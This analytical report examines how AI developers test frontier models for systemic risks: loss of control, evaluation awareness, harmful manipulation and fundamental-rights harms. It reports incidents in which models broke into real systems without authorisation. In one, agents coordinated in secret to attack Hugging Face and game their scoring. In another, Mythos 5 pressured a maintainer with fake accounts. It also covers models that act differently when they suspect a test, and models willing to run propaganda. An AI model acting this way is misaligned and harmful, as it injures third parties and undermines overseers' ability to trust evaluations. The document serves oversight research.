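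Google also prepares a written argument, called a safety case, for any model that reaches either of its two critical research levels. A model that reaches only the stealth level gets a risk assessment but no safety case.

### Incidents that changed the rating

In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card to say that alignment risk was "very low" rather than "low". On 24 July, the Opus 5 card still described the risk from the public version of that model as very low. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", and it kept that rating for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

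The reason was a series of incidents in cyber evaluations. Anthropic thought its written argument probably still supported a lower rating, but the incidents had made the company less certain. This was a sensible response to surprising evidence, but it also shows that Anthropic had been more confident in the argument than it later thought justified.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August. It then scanned about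 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The lack of known incidents before July was therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it had seemed.

AISI had a separate incident in July while testing Mythos 5, this time with internet access it had provided deliberately. Anthropic reported that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by October it had resumed most of its testing after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

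In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from each other. About 700 took part in the attack, which lasted several days. They seemed to do so mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that draws on METR's findings, says that at least 20 agents questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

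The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in how developers define and test loss of control. OpenAI's tiers describe what a single model can do, and a test that runs one agent at a time can't show what hundreds of copies will do together. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents coordinated to pursue goals they couldn't have achieved individually. The attack also happened during an evaluation, so a decision not to release the model couldn't have prevented it. A developer that tests a model only to decide whether to release it may take much of the risk before making that decision.

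### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if the model would act in much the same way outside them. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it assumes that no real person can get hurt.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one pre-release alignment test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which investigators examine a model's internal activity in each audit transcript for signs that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should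 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the 43% could include effects that matter very differently for the audit. If a model noticed a test and as a result explained its answer more carefully, the audit would still be a good guide to its normal conduct, but if it noticed and decided not to cheat, the audit would be misleading.

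In their investigations of the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Better training would mean lower risk in real use, while awareness of the test would mean that the test had become less informative.

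Bad behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less strongly. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 targeted real people in it.

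Testers often read a model's written reasoning to learn whether it suspects a test, but this may become less reliable. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's method of examining a model's internal activity could catch some of these cases, but outside evaluators often don't have the access it requires.

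## Can harmful manipulation be measured before a model is released?

Harmful manipulation is the last of the Code's four specified risks, and the leading developers disagree about whether to address it by testing models before release. OpenAI sets no tiers for it and argues that monitoring a model after release may suit the risk better. Google DeepMind runs experiments to see whether a chatbot can change what people believe and do. Anthropic tells its models to run a propaganda campaign in a simulated social media environment.

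Harmful manipulation is hard to measure partly because its success depends on how people respond. A program can check whether an exploit works, and a biologist can mark an answer about a failed experiment, but nobody can tell from a model's output alone whether a voter would have believed it. A test also has to distinguish harmful manipulation from other persuasion, which is legal and often useful. A health leaflet and a scam, for example, both try to change people's behaviour.

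### Three readings of one category

The Code's description covers influence on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions, and each developer has narrowed it. Anthropic gives the wording of its two tiers in the Mythos 5.1 system card.

| Developer | What the risk or level covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Distortion of people's behaviour, including through influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns | None |
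| Google | A model can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings as people interact with it, adding expected harm at severe scale | One critical level, which Google calls exploratory |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | A model can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that normally needs several sophisticated actors | Yes |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | A model can run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust, and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing | Yes |

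Anthropic's and Google's definitions would cover different models. A model that wrote millions of convincing posts without ever talking to its targets could reach Anthropic's Tier 1 but might not fit Google's definition, which is about interactions with the model. A model that could talk a finance minister into a disastrous decision over several weeks would fit Google's definition, but it wouldn't reach either of Anthropic's tiers unless it could also do the work of a campaign.

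Anthropic is the only one of the three to use numbers. It doesn't explain in the card how it counts the steps of a campaign or measures a percentage of oversight, so outsiders would have trouble applying the tiers.

All three approaches are recent. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's level in September 2025 as part of the framework's third version. In April 2026, Google kept the level as exploratory, warned that it might change substantially, and didn't add a lower "tracked" level for manipulation. Anthropic sets its tiers in the Frontier Compliance Framework, but its December 2025 announcement of that framework didn't list manipulation among the risks. The AI Office discussed manipulation scenarios in March 2026, but the Code still leaves the choice of definition and test to developers.

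### Is the model willing to persuade?

The available tests measure three separate quantities:

- Willingness to persuade is how often a model goes along with a request to talk people into something harmful.
- Power to persuade is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model.
- Ability to run a campaign is how well a model does the practical work, such as creating fake accounts, choosing audiences and recovering from bans.

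A model can score high on willingness to manipulate people and low on ability to do so, or the reverse. A model that always refuses might produce very effective propaganda once somebody removes its refusal training, while one that agrees to every request might convince nobody.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has published the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which tests whether models are willing to persuade people of harmful things. The tester tells a model to persuade a user of a statement, shows it the user's opinion, and checks whether the model tries. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to calls to join a terrorist group. When FAR.AI first ran the test in August 2025, it found that models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily tried to persuade someone else to commit one.

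FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models six months later. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users on clearly harmful topics. Both models also refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had nearly always accepted. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder and child sexual abuse. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had tried to persuade users in 35% of cases on the same topics.

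Gemini's result depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. The original instructions described the exercise as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in 75% of cases. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering made an even bigger difference. It tried in about 90% of cases on the low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings.

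Google had commissioned its own outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro, and the result was more reassuring. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the testers used about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, and overtly harmful responses were rare. Google DeepMind doesn't say how the testers worded the prompts, so readers can't tell why the two results differ. But if most of the prompts asked for harmful help directly, FAR.AI's August findings would explain much of the difference.

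Willingness is the easiest of the three quantities to measure because it doesn't require human participants. Developers can also change it, as the results for GPT and Claude show. But a low score only shows how a model responds to requests it recognises as harmful. In cyber tests, contractors got past Fable 5.1's safeguards by splitting a task into harmless-looking requests, and a propagandist could try the same with a set of social media posts. FAR.AI's results also have no threshold attached, so no score would oblige a developer to delay a release.

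### Can the model change people's minds?

Researchers have to test a model on people to find out whether it can persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants. They were recruited through online platforms, with 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and covered three topics, which were public policy, personal finance and health.

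Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, for example, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Another group talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
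- The control group read a set of cards that also favoured one side, and didn't talk to a model.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again, and the researchers recorded whether it had strengthened in the direction the model or cards supported, or had switched to that side.

The researchers also wanted to know whether people would act on their new opinions, so they offered each participant two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus, up to $3 in the US, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to speak to an adviser and invest a small extra bonus in the funds they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements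 were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The table shows where talking to the model made a statistically significant difference compared with reading the cards.

| Subject | Opinion became stronger | Opinion switched sides | Petition or request for advice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, for both models | Yes, for both models | Yes, for both models | No |
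| Finance | Yes, and more so for the model told to manipulate | Yes, for both models | No | Yes, for both models |
| Health | Less often than with the cards, for the model not told to manipulate | Yes, but only for the model told to manipulate | No | No |

The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where neither version changed what people did. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are harder to manipulate about their health, because the measured effect depends on the baseline, as it does for uplift in biology. The cards used as the health baseline looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, which might be a result of its safety training.

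Results also varied by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health studies, even though their opinions strengthened less often. A developer that tested only in the UK or the US, or measured only opinions, would have missed this pattern.

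### More manipulation, but not more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt, making false promises and inventing urgency. They used another language model to do the counting and checked its judgements against people's. In the policy studies, 30.3% of responses contained at least one tactic when the researchers had told the model to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't.

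The model that used these tactics over three times as often wasn't significantly better at changing policy opinions or getting people to act. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Still, a developer can't estimate a model's effect on people by counting manipulative phrases in its output, even though that would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of participants.

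The experiment can't show whether a person who switches sides after a conversation was manipulated or rationally persuaded. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and rational persuasion as influence that relies on facts and evidence the person can examine. They acknowledge this limitation by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". A model that won people over with honest arguments could therefore reach a threshold based on that measure. Some of the difference between the model and the cards may also come from people being able to ask the model questions, as the researchers suggest for finance.

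They still have a good reason to count tactics. On their definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass their judgement. The 8.8% figure is also a reason to worry about ordinary commercial use. A company that gave a chatbot a sales target, without intending to deceive anyone, might find that the chatbot sometimes frightened customers or made them feel guilty.

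The experiment differs most from the Code's wording in the severity of the harm. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to participants, so they measured small decisions involving a few dollars. They also tested one conversation at a time, whereas the Code emphasises long exchanges and large populations. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Google DeepMind is exploring how to run ethical tests on deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and models that act autonomously.

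### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind had already used a smaller version of this experiment to assess Gemini 3 Pro before its release in November 2025. All 610 participants were in the UK, and the subject was public policy. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards.

Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models persuaded people. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't near the alert threshold and hadn't reached the critical level. Its account of the manipulation tests gives no figure for the alert threshold, so readers can't check how far the model was from it.

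Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to give much reassurance about the difference between the models. The estimated effect on one measure, whether people switched sides, had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the increase to be statistically significant.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 of 200 people switch sides after talking to a model, compared with 10 of 100 who read the cards. The odds of switching are 40 to 160 with the model and 10 to 90 with the cards. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. With a, b, c and d standing for those four counts, the usual 95% confidence interval is

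odds ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

which runs from about 1.1 to 4.7. Now suppose that a newer model, tested against its own group of 100 card readers, gets 67 of 200 people to switch. Its odds ratio is about 4.5, twice as high as the older model's. Even so, the difference between the two ratios isn't statistically significant, mainly because so few card readers switched in either study.

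Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the difference isn't statistically significant and could also be due to chance. The larger study had more than sixteen times as many participants, but it doesn't resolve this because it didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the release decision, how far the model is from the threshold matters more than how much has changed since the last model, and only Google DeepMind knows that distance.

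Gemini 3 Pro therefore counts as having been tested against a threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind has published less about later Gemini models. In July 2026, it still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, though its model cards also summarise results. Google's framework requires a complete assessment before the first release of a new frontier model. Later versions need one only if they have changed enough to undermine the earlier judgement.

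### Can the model run a campaign?

Anthropic tests whether a model could do the work of a propaganda team. It gives a helpful-only model tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results on several simulated platforms, then tells it to run a campaign. The platforms impose bans and limit how often an account can post.

In the first of two scenarios, voter suppression, the model has to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate by making a coordinated campaign look like a grassroots movement. In the second, domestic polarisation, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture.

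Anthropic introduced the test with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of that part of the system card, gives the average share of 70 success criteria that each model met:

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria for voter suppression and 29 for polarisation. Anthropic concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign, and external evaluators agreed. The model was weak at managing networks of fake people, coordinating what they posted and deceiving targets at scale.

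For Opus 5 in July, Anthropic made the test harder and more realistic. A model now had to obtain a phone number and an email address to create an account. It could read replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's goal halfway through. Anthropic also varied the number of fake people, the platforms and the length of the campaign, and rewrote the scoring to make it more objective. The new scores are medians of eight attempts at the highest difficulty, out of 32, so they aren't comparable with the earlier percentages.

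| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was "well below" the capability needed to run an operation autonomously. Less than six weeks later, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range it associates with Tier 2. On the polarisation scenario, Opus 5 scored 26 out of 32 and Mythos 5.1 scored 28.5. Anthropic doesn't say in either card where the Tier 2 range begins, so readers can't tell how scores this close led to such different conclusions.

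Anthropic called the Tier 2 result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive for two reasons. One was saturation, meaning the model scored at or near the maximum the simulation could measure. The updated version had lasted for only one further release.

The other reason was that Claude models played the campaign's targets. The definition of Tier 2 partly concerns effects on people, such as whether they come to trust the model and whether their new beliefs last. A simulated user might be easier or harder to fool than a person. Google DeepMind's experiment uses real people, but it measures their opinions immediately after one conversation, so it wouldn't show whether any change in opinion lasts either.

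Both reasons are good grounds for not declaring that Mythos 5.1 has reached Tier 2, and equally good grounds for not ruling it out. When Anthropic is this uncertain in biology, it treats the model as if it had reached CB-1 and applies the matching safeguards. For manipulation, it left the question open and said it would keep improving its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test. It didn't name any safeguard that a Tier 2 finding would have required.

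Anthropic has some protection in place, since its fully trained models, with their refusal training intact, declined to take part in either scenario. But these refusals are evidence only about the models' willingness to help, and both scenarios break Anthropic's rules so openly that a model could hardly mistake them for legitimate work. An experienced operator would probably describe the job as ordinary marketing.

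Manipulation still counts as tested against a threshold for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic set the tiers, published the scores and said it couldn't reach a verdict. But the test measures only part of what Tier 2 describes, since it can show whether a model keeps a campaign going with little help but not whether anyone believes the campaign.

### Would monitoring work better?

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks but not for manipulation. It says its approach is at an early stage and that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". The manipulation entry in its list of risk tiers mentions a "risk tier" that may change but doesn't describe one. On this public evidence, OpenAI has described the category but not turned it into a concrete evaluation.

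OpenAI doesn't develop the argument further, but its competitors' results provide much of the missing support. Google DeepMind found that a result for one subject or country doesn't predict the result for another. A general-purpose model can discuss any subject with people in any country, so no developer could run enough experiments to cover its likely uses. Anthropic found that a simulated campaign can't establish how real people would react. If human experiments are too narrow and simulations are too artificial, a pass mark based on either could give false confidence.

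Monitoring also suits this kind of harm. A single misleading post usually does little damage, and the same text might be harmless in a novel or a training course for journalists. An influence operation becomes dangerous when someone distributes such posts through many fake accounts and hides who is behind them. A developer may be able to spot that pattern in how people use its service, but not before the service has users. Restricting a model's ability to write persuasively would also hinder health campaigns and legitimate political parties.

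Developers may also have more time to respond to manipulation than to a weapon such as a pathogen, which they can't recall once it is released. For example, a developer can close a propagandist's accounts during a campaign. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

This is a strong reason not to rely on a single test score, but a much weaker reason not to test at all. A test that can't predict an election result can still rule out some capabilities. If a helpful-only model can't keep a simulated campaign running without constant help, the developer has good evidence that it couldn't run a real one alone. Anthropic drew that conclusion about Opus 5. Its test also revealed the improvement in Mythos 5.1 before release, whereas monitoring could have revealed it only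 after someone had used the model for a campaign and been noticed.

Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI can see what people ask its models to write, but it generally can't see who reads the result on another platform or whether they believe it. It can't monitor a stolen copy of a model. Slow harm also can't always be reversed. If a campaign keeps people from voting in the last days before an election, closing the accounts a week later won't change the result.

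A system that looks for coordinated campaigns could also miss private manipulation. A chatbot that gradually influenced one senior official would fit the Code's description of the risk but wouldn't look like an influence operation. Manipulation can also happen without a malicious user to detect. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in some responses when the researchers had given it only a goal and told it not to deceive.

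OpenAI monitors for cyber misuse after release, but it also tests cyber capabilities against tiers beforehand, even though the harm from a cyberattack also depends on the target and the attacker. Manipulation is harder to test, which could justify wider safety margins and more cautious claims, but the Code still requires measurable tiers for it. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in the full version of its framework.

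Monitoring also needs a threshold if it is to affect decisions. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework how much manipulation, or what kind, it would have to detect before restricting or withdrawing a model. It could set a threshold without solving the problems of testing on people. For example, it could commit to restricting a model's access to social media tools if investigators found the model running most of a real campaign by itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could also compare their test scores with cases like that.

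## What happens to risks to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole?

OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but publishes no tiers for it. Its list leaves out discrimination, damage to mental health and most other harms in the Code's open-ended categories. Developers test for some of these harms, for example by checking how a model responds to a user who mentions suicide. They report these results separately from those for the specified risks and don't say what score would delay a release.

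### How fundamental rights moved down the list

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes considerable tension during the drafting of the Code. One camp wanted "systemic risk" to mean mainly extreme harms to society, including threats to human survival. The other wanted equal attention to fundamental rights, because violations may already be happening and may affect many vulnerable people. Opponents of the broader reading objected that it would create more uncertainty and make it harder for developers to estimate their costs.

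The extreme-harms camp gained ground in the second and third drafts, and the final version partly reversed this. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, trace the main changes:

| Draft | Treatment of fundamental rights |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | One list of six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination |
| December 2024 | A main list, with risks such as loss of oversight, and a list of "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights |
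| March 2025 | The same split, but developers now had only to give the lesser list "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 (final) | Four specified risks, plus a duty to search five broad types of risk, including fundamental rights, for others |

Critics of the December draft argued that it contradicted the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk doesn't rank the harms it names, and that it made assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional. They accused the drafters of the March version of putting corporate interests ahead of human rights. Companies, especially foreign ones, opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly said they might not sign, and the US administration supported them. Torchio and Goodger also cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that found industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission.

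Reviewers disagree about the final text. Torchio and Goodger welcome it because they think it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues see a "fundamental rights gap", since the four specified risks barely mention rights except under manipulation. Hacker and colleagues' reading fits the text better, because a developer must always assess cyber offence but has to assess discrimination in full only if it first decides that discrimination is systemic. The final version is still stronger than the March draft because the search for systemic risks is now compulsory. Even so, Torchio and Goodger ask the AI Office to add discrimination to the Code's appendix at the next review, due by 2027.

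The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had a narrower view of its scope. In a statement accompanying the AI Office's Code, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to "the frontier of capabilities".

### Harms that get less common as models improve

That request reflects the Act's wording, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider what "specific" could mean. Requiring the whole category of harm to be new would exclude almost every risk, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. But almost any risk would qualify if advanced models only needed to have the relevant ability, such as writing text. They reluctantly conclude that the best reading is between these two, in which a risk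 counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

This reading gives some odd results when applied to real harms. Environmental damage seems to qualify, since the largest models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. False statements by models, known as hallucinations, may not qualify, because they become less frequent as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite one study in which the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, though even a 29% error rate could do a great deal of damage. They see one narrow argument for including hallucinations, which is that advanced models state falsehoods more convincingly, so people are more likely to act on them.

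A developer can therefore exclude some serious harms without misreading the Act. Sexualised deepfakes are another example. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the frontier already produce them, so a developer could argue that its newer model adds little to the risk.

### What OpenAI's definition leaves out

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk narrows the scope further. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These examples fit a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, where one event harms many people, but not harm that comes from millions of separate conversations.

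*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. Suppose that bad financial advice from the model costs one in every 1,000 of them $10,000. The losses would total about $1.6 billion, well over $1 billion, but they would come from about 159,000 separate incidents. If the same number of people instead became emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or lost job opportunities because of its bias, the harm might not show up in either figure.

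OpenAI's wording could cover such cases, because it introduces its examples of severe harm with "including". But the company then names only the four specified risks as the categories its definition "currently addresses". OpenAI says it chose them through a holistic assessment that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts and governments. It doesn't say which other risks it considered or why it rejected them.

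The Code allows a developer to reach this conclusion and settle on the four only after analysing all five types of risk, and the AI Office could still disagree with the result. Neither the Code nor the Act limits systemic risk to single incidents, and the Code treats a risk's growth with the number of users as a reason to consider it systemic. A developer that used the single-incident test to decide which risks to put on its initial list would be skipping a required step.

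Outsiders can't tell which of these OpenAI did, but the AI Office should be able to, because the Model Report must describe how the developer searched for further risks. The Commission seems to expect developers to consider more than the four risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. However, the article is a news agency's summary of an announcement, not legal guidance.

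The Code's rules on serious incidents are also much broader than OpenAI's examples. If a model's involvement leads to serious harm to one person's mental health, or to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the developer must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. A developer may therefore have to report a type of harm that it had never assessed before release.

### No fifth risk

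None of the three developers with the most detailed public frameworks names a systemic risk beyond the four that the Code specifies. Anthropic's compliance framework covers those four. Google's adds research automation, but the Code already treats models that build or improve other models as a source of loss of control. The three companies may have considered other risks in their Model Reports.

Some outside researchers use the same four specified risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sort 19 public benchmarks under these risks and use them to grade 18 models. They link each benchmark to a particular harm, then link that harm to one of the four risks. Their dashboard lets readers compare companies on cyber offence but has no row for fundamental rights or public health. The researchers say that their mapping involves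 judgement and that experts could reasonably disagree with it.

Sorting tests by the model capabilities and propensities they measure would make these harms easier to see. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) does this by mapping benchmark questions to the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities. Those lists include discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate, so tests for both can be classified even if no developer has called either a systemic risk.

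### Tests in other parts of the system card

Developers do test for several of these harms. Anthropic's system cards cover political even-handedness, social bias, election integrity, child safety, and suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also tests how its models handle conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance. The companies use these tests mainly to check whether the model behaves well and its ordinary safeguards work, rather than to assess systemic risks.

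Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses pairs of requests that differ only in their political direction. One request might ask the model to argue that a health law has improved the healthcare system, and the other that the law has made it worse. Another model then judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and willing to engage. Anthropic published the method in November 2025 with results for 1,350 pairs:

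| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

All these models have successors, but the results show that the test can clearly separate Llama 4 from the rest. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much. The test measures whether a model treats both sides alike, not whether its answers are accurate, so a model that gave equally misleading answers to both sides could score 100%. It also can't show whether a model that favors one side would affect an election.

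OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its wellbeing tests, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people or responsibilities, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

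OpenAI had already released the older version of GPT-5 when it published that version's 50% score. The test led to a better model, but it didn't prevent the release of one that failed half the time. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, which should reveal the problem earlier, but it didn't publish a minimum score.

Anthropic didn't set a pass mark for political even-handedness either, so both tests count as testing without a threshold. A very bad result might still lead a company to delay a model, since no developer wants to release a chatbot that encourages suicide. But the company would decide case by case, and outsiders would have no public commitment to hold it to.

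### Following one risk from category to test

Bias in recruitment shows how far a developer could get by treating one of these harms like a specified risk. Suppose many employers buy software that uses the same AI model to sort job applications, and the model rates applicants from one ethnic group slightly lower than equally qualified applicants from another.

The developer would have to decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues collect mixed evidence: some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because businesses use the most advanced models for so many purposes. They also see an effect on the EU market, since biased software stops employers from hiring the people best suited to the job. This conclusion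 is reasonable, but it depends more on how widely people use the model than on its special capabilities. A developer could argue in good faith that the risk is not systemic.

A scenario for biased hiring is easy to write. An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can try another company, but if both companies use the same model, the applicant may face the same bias again. Hacker and colleagues call this a monoculture effect, in which one model's errors affect hiring, lending and other decisions at once.

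The scenario depends on a propensity, because the model can rate applicants fairly but tends not to. Testers need to reproduce normal use, including the instructions that recruitment companies give the model, which the developer may not know. A helpful-only model is of little use here, since the employer isn't trying to get past a refusal.

The developer then has to choose a task. Many bias benchmarks contain questions about two people, such as which of them is bad with computers, without enough information to answer. The model passes if it says it can't tell. A model could answer every such question correctly and still rank job applications unfairly, because the benchmark never requires it to choose between people. A better proxy would be to give the model identical CVs under names that suggest different ethnic groups, and compare how many from each group it recommends for interview.

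Suppose the model recommends 30% of CVs from group A and 29% from group B. For recommendation rates p and q, with n CVs in each group and each CV rated separately, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p − q) ± 1.96 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n)

With 1,000 CVs per group, the interval runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points, so the developer can't tell whether there is any bias. With 20,000 per group, it runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points, so the developer can detect a difference. Running that many trials on a computer costs little, so sample size isn't the main obstacle.

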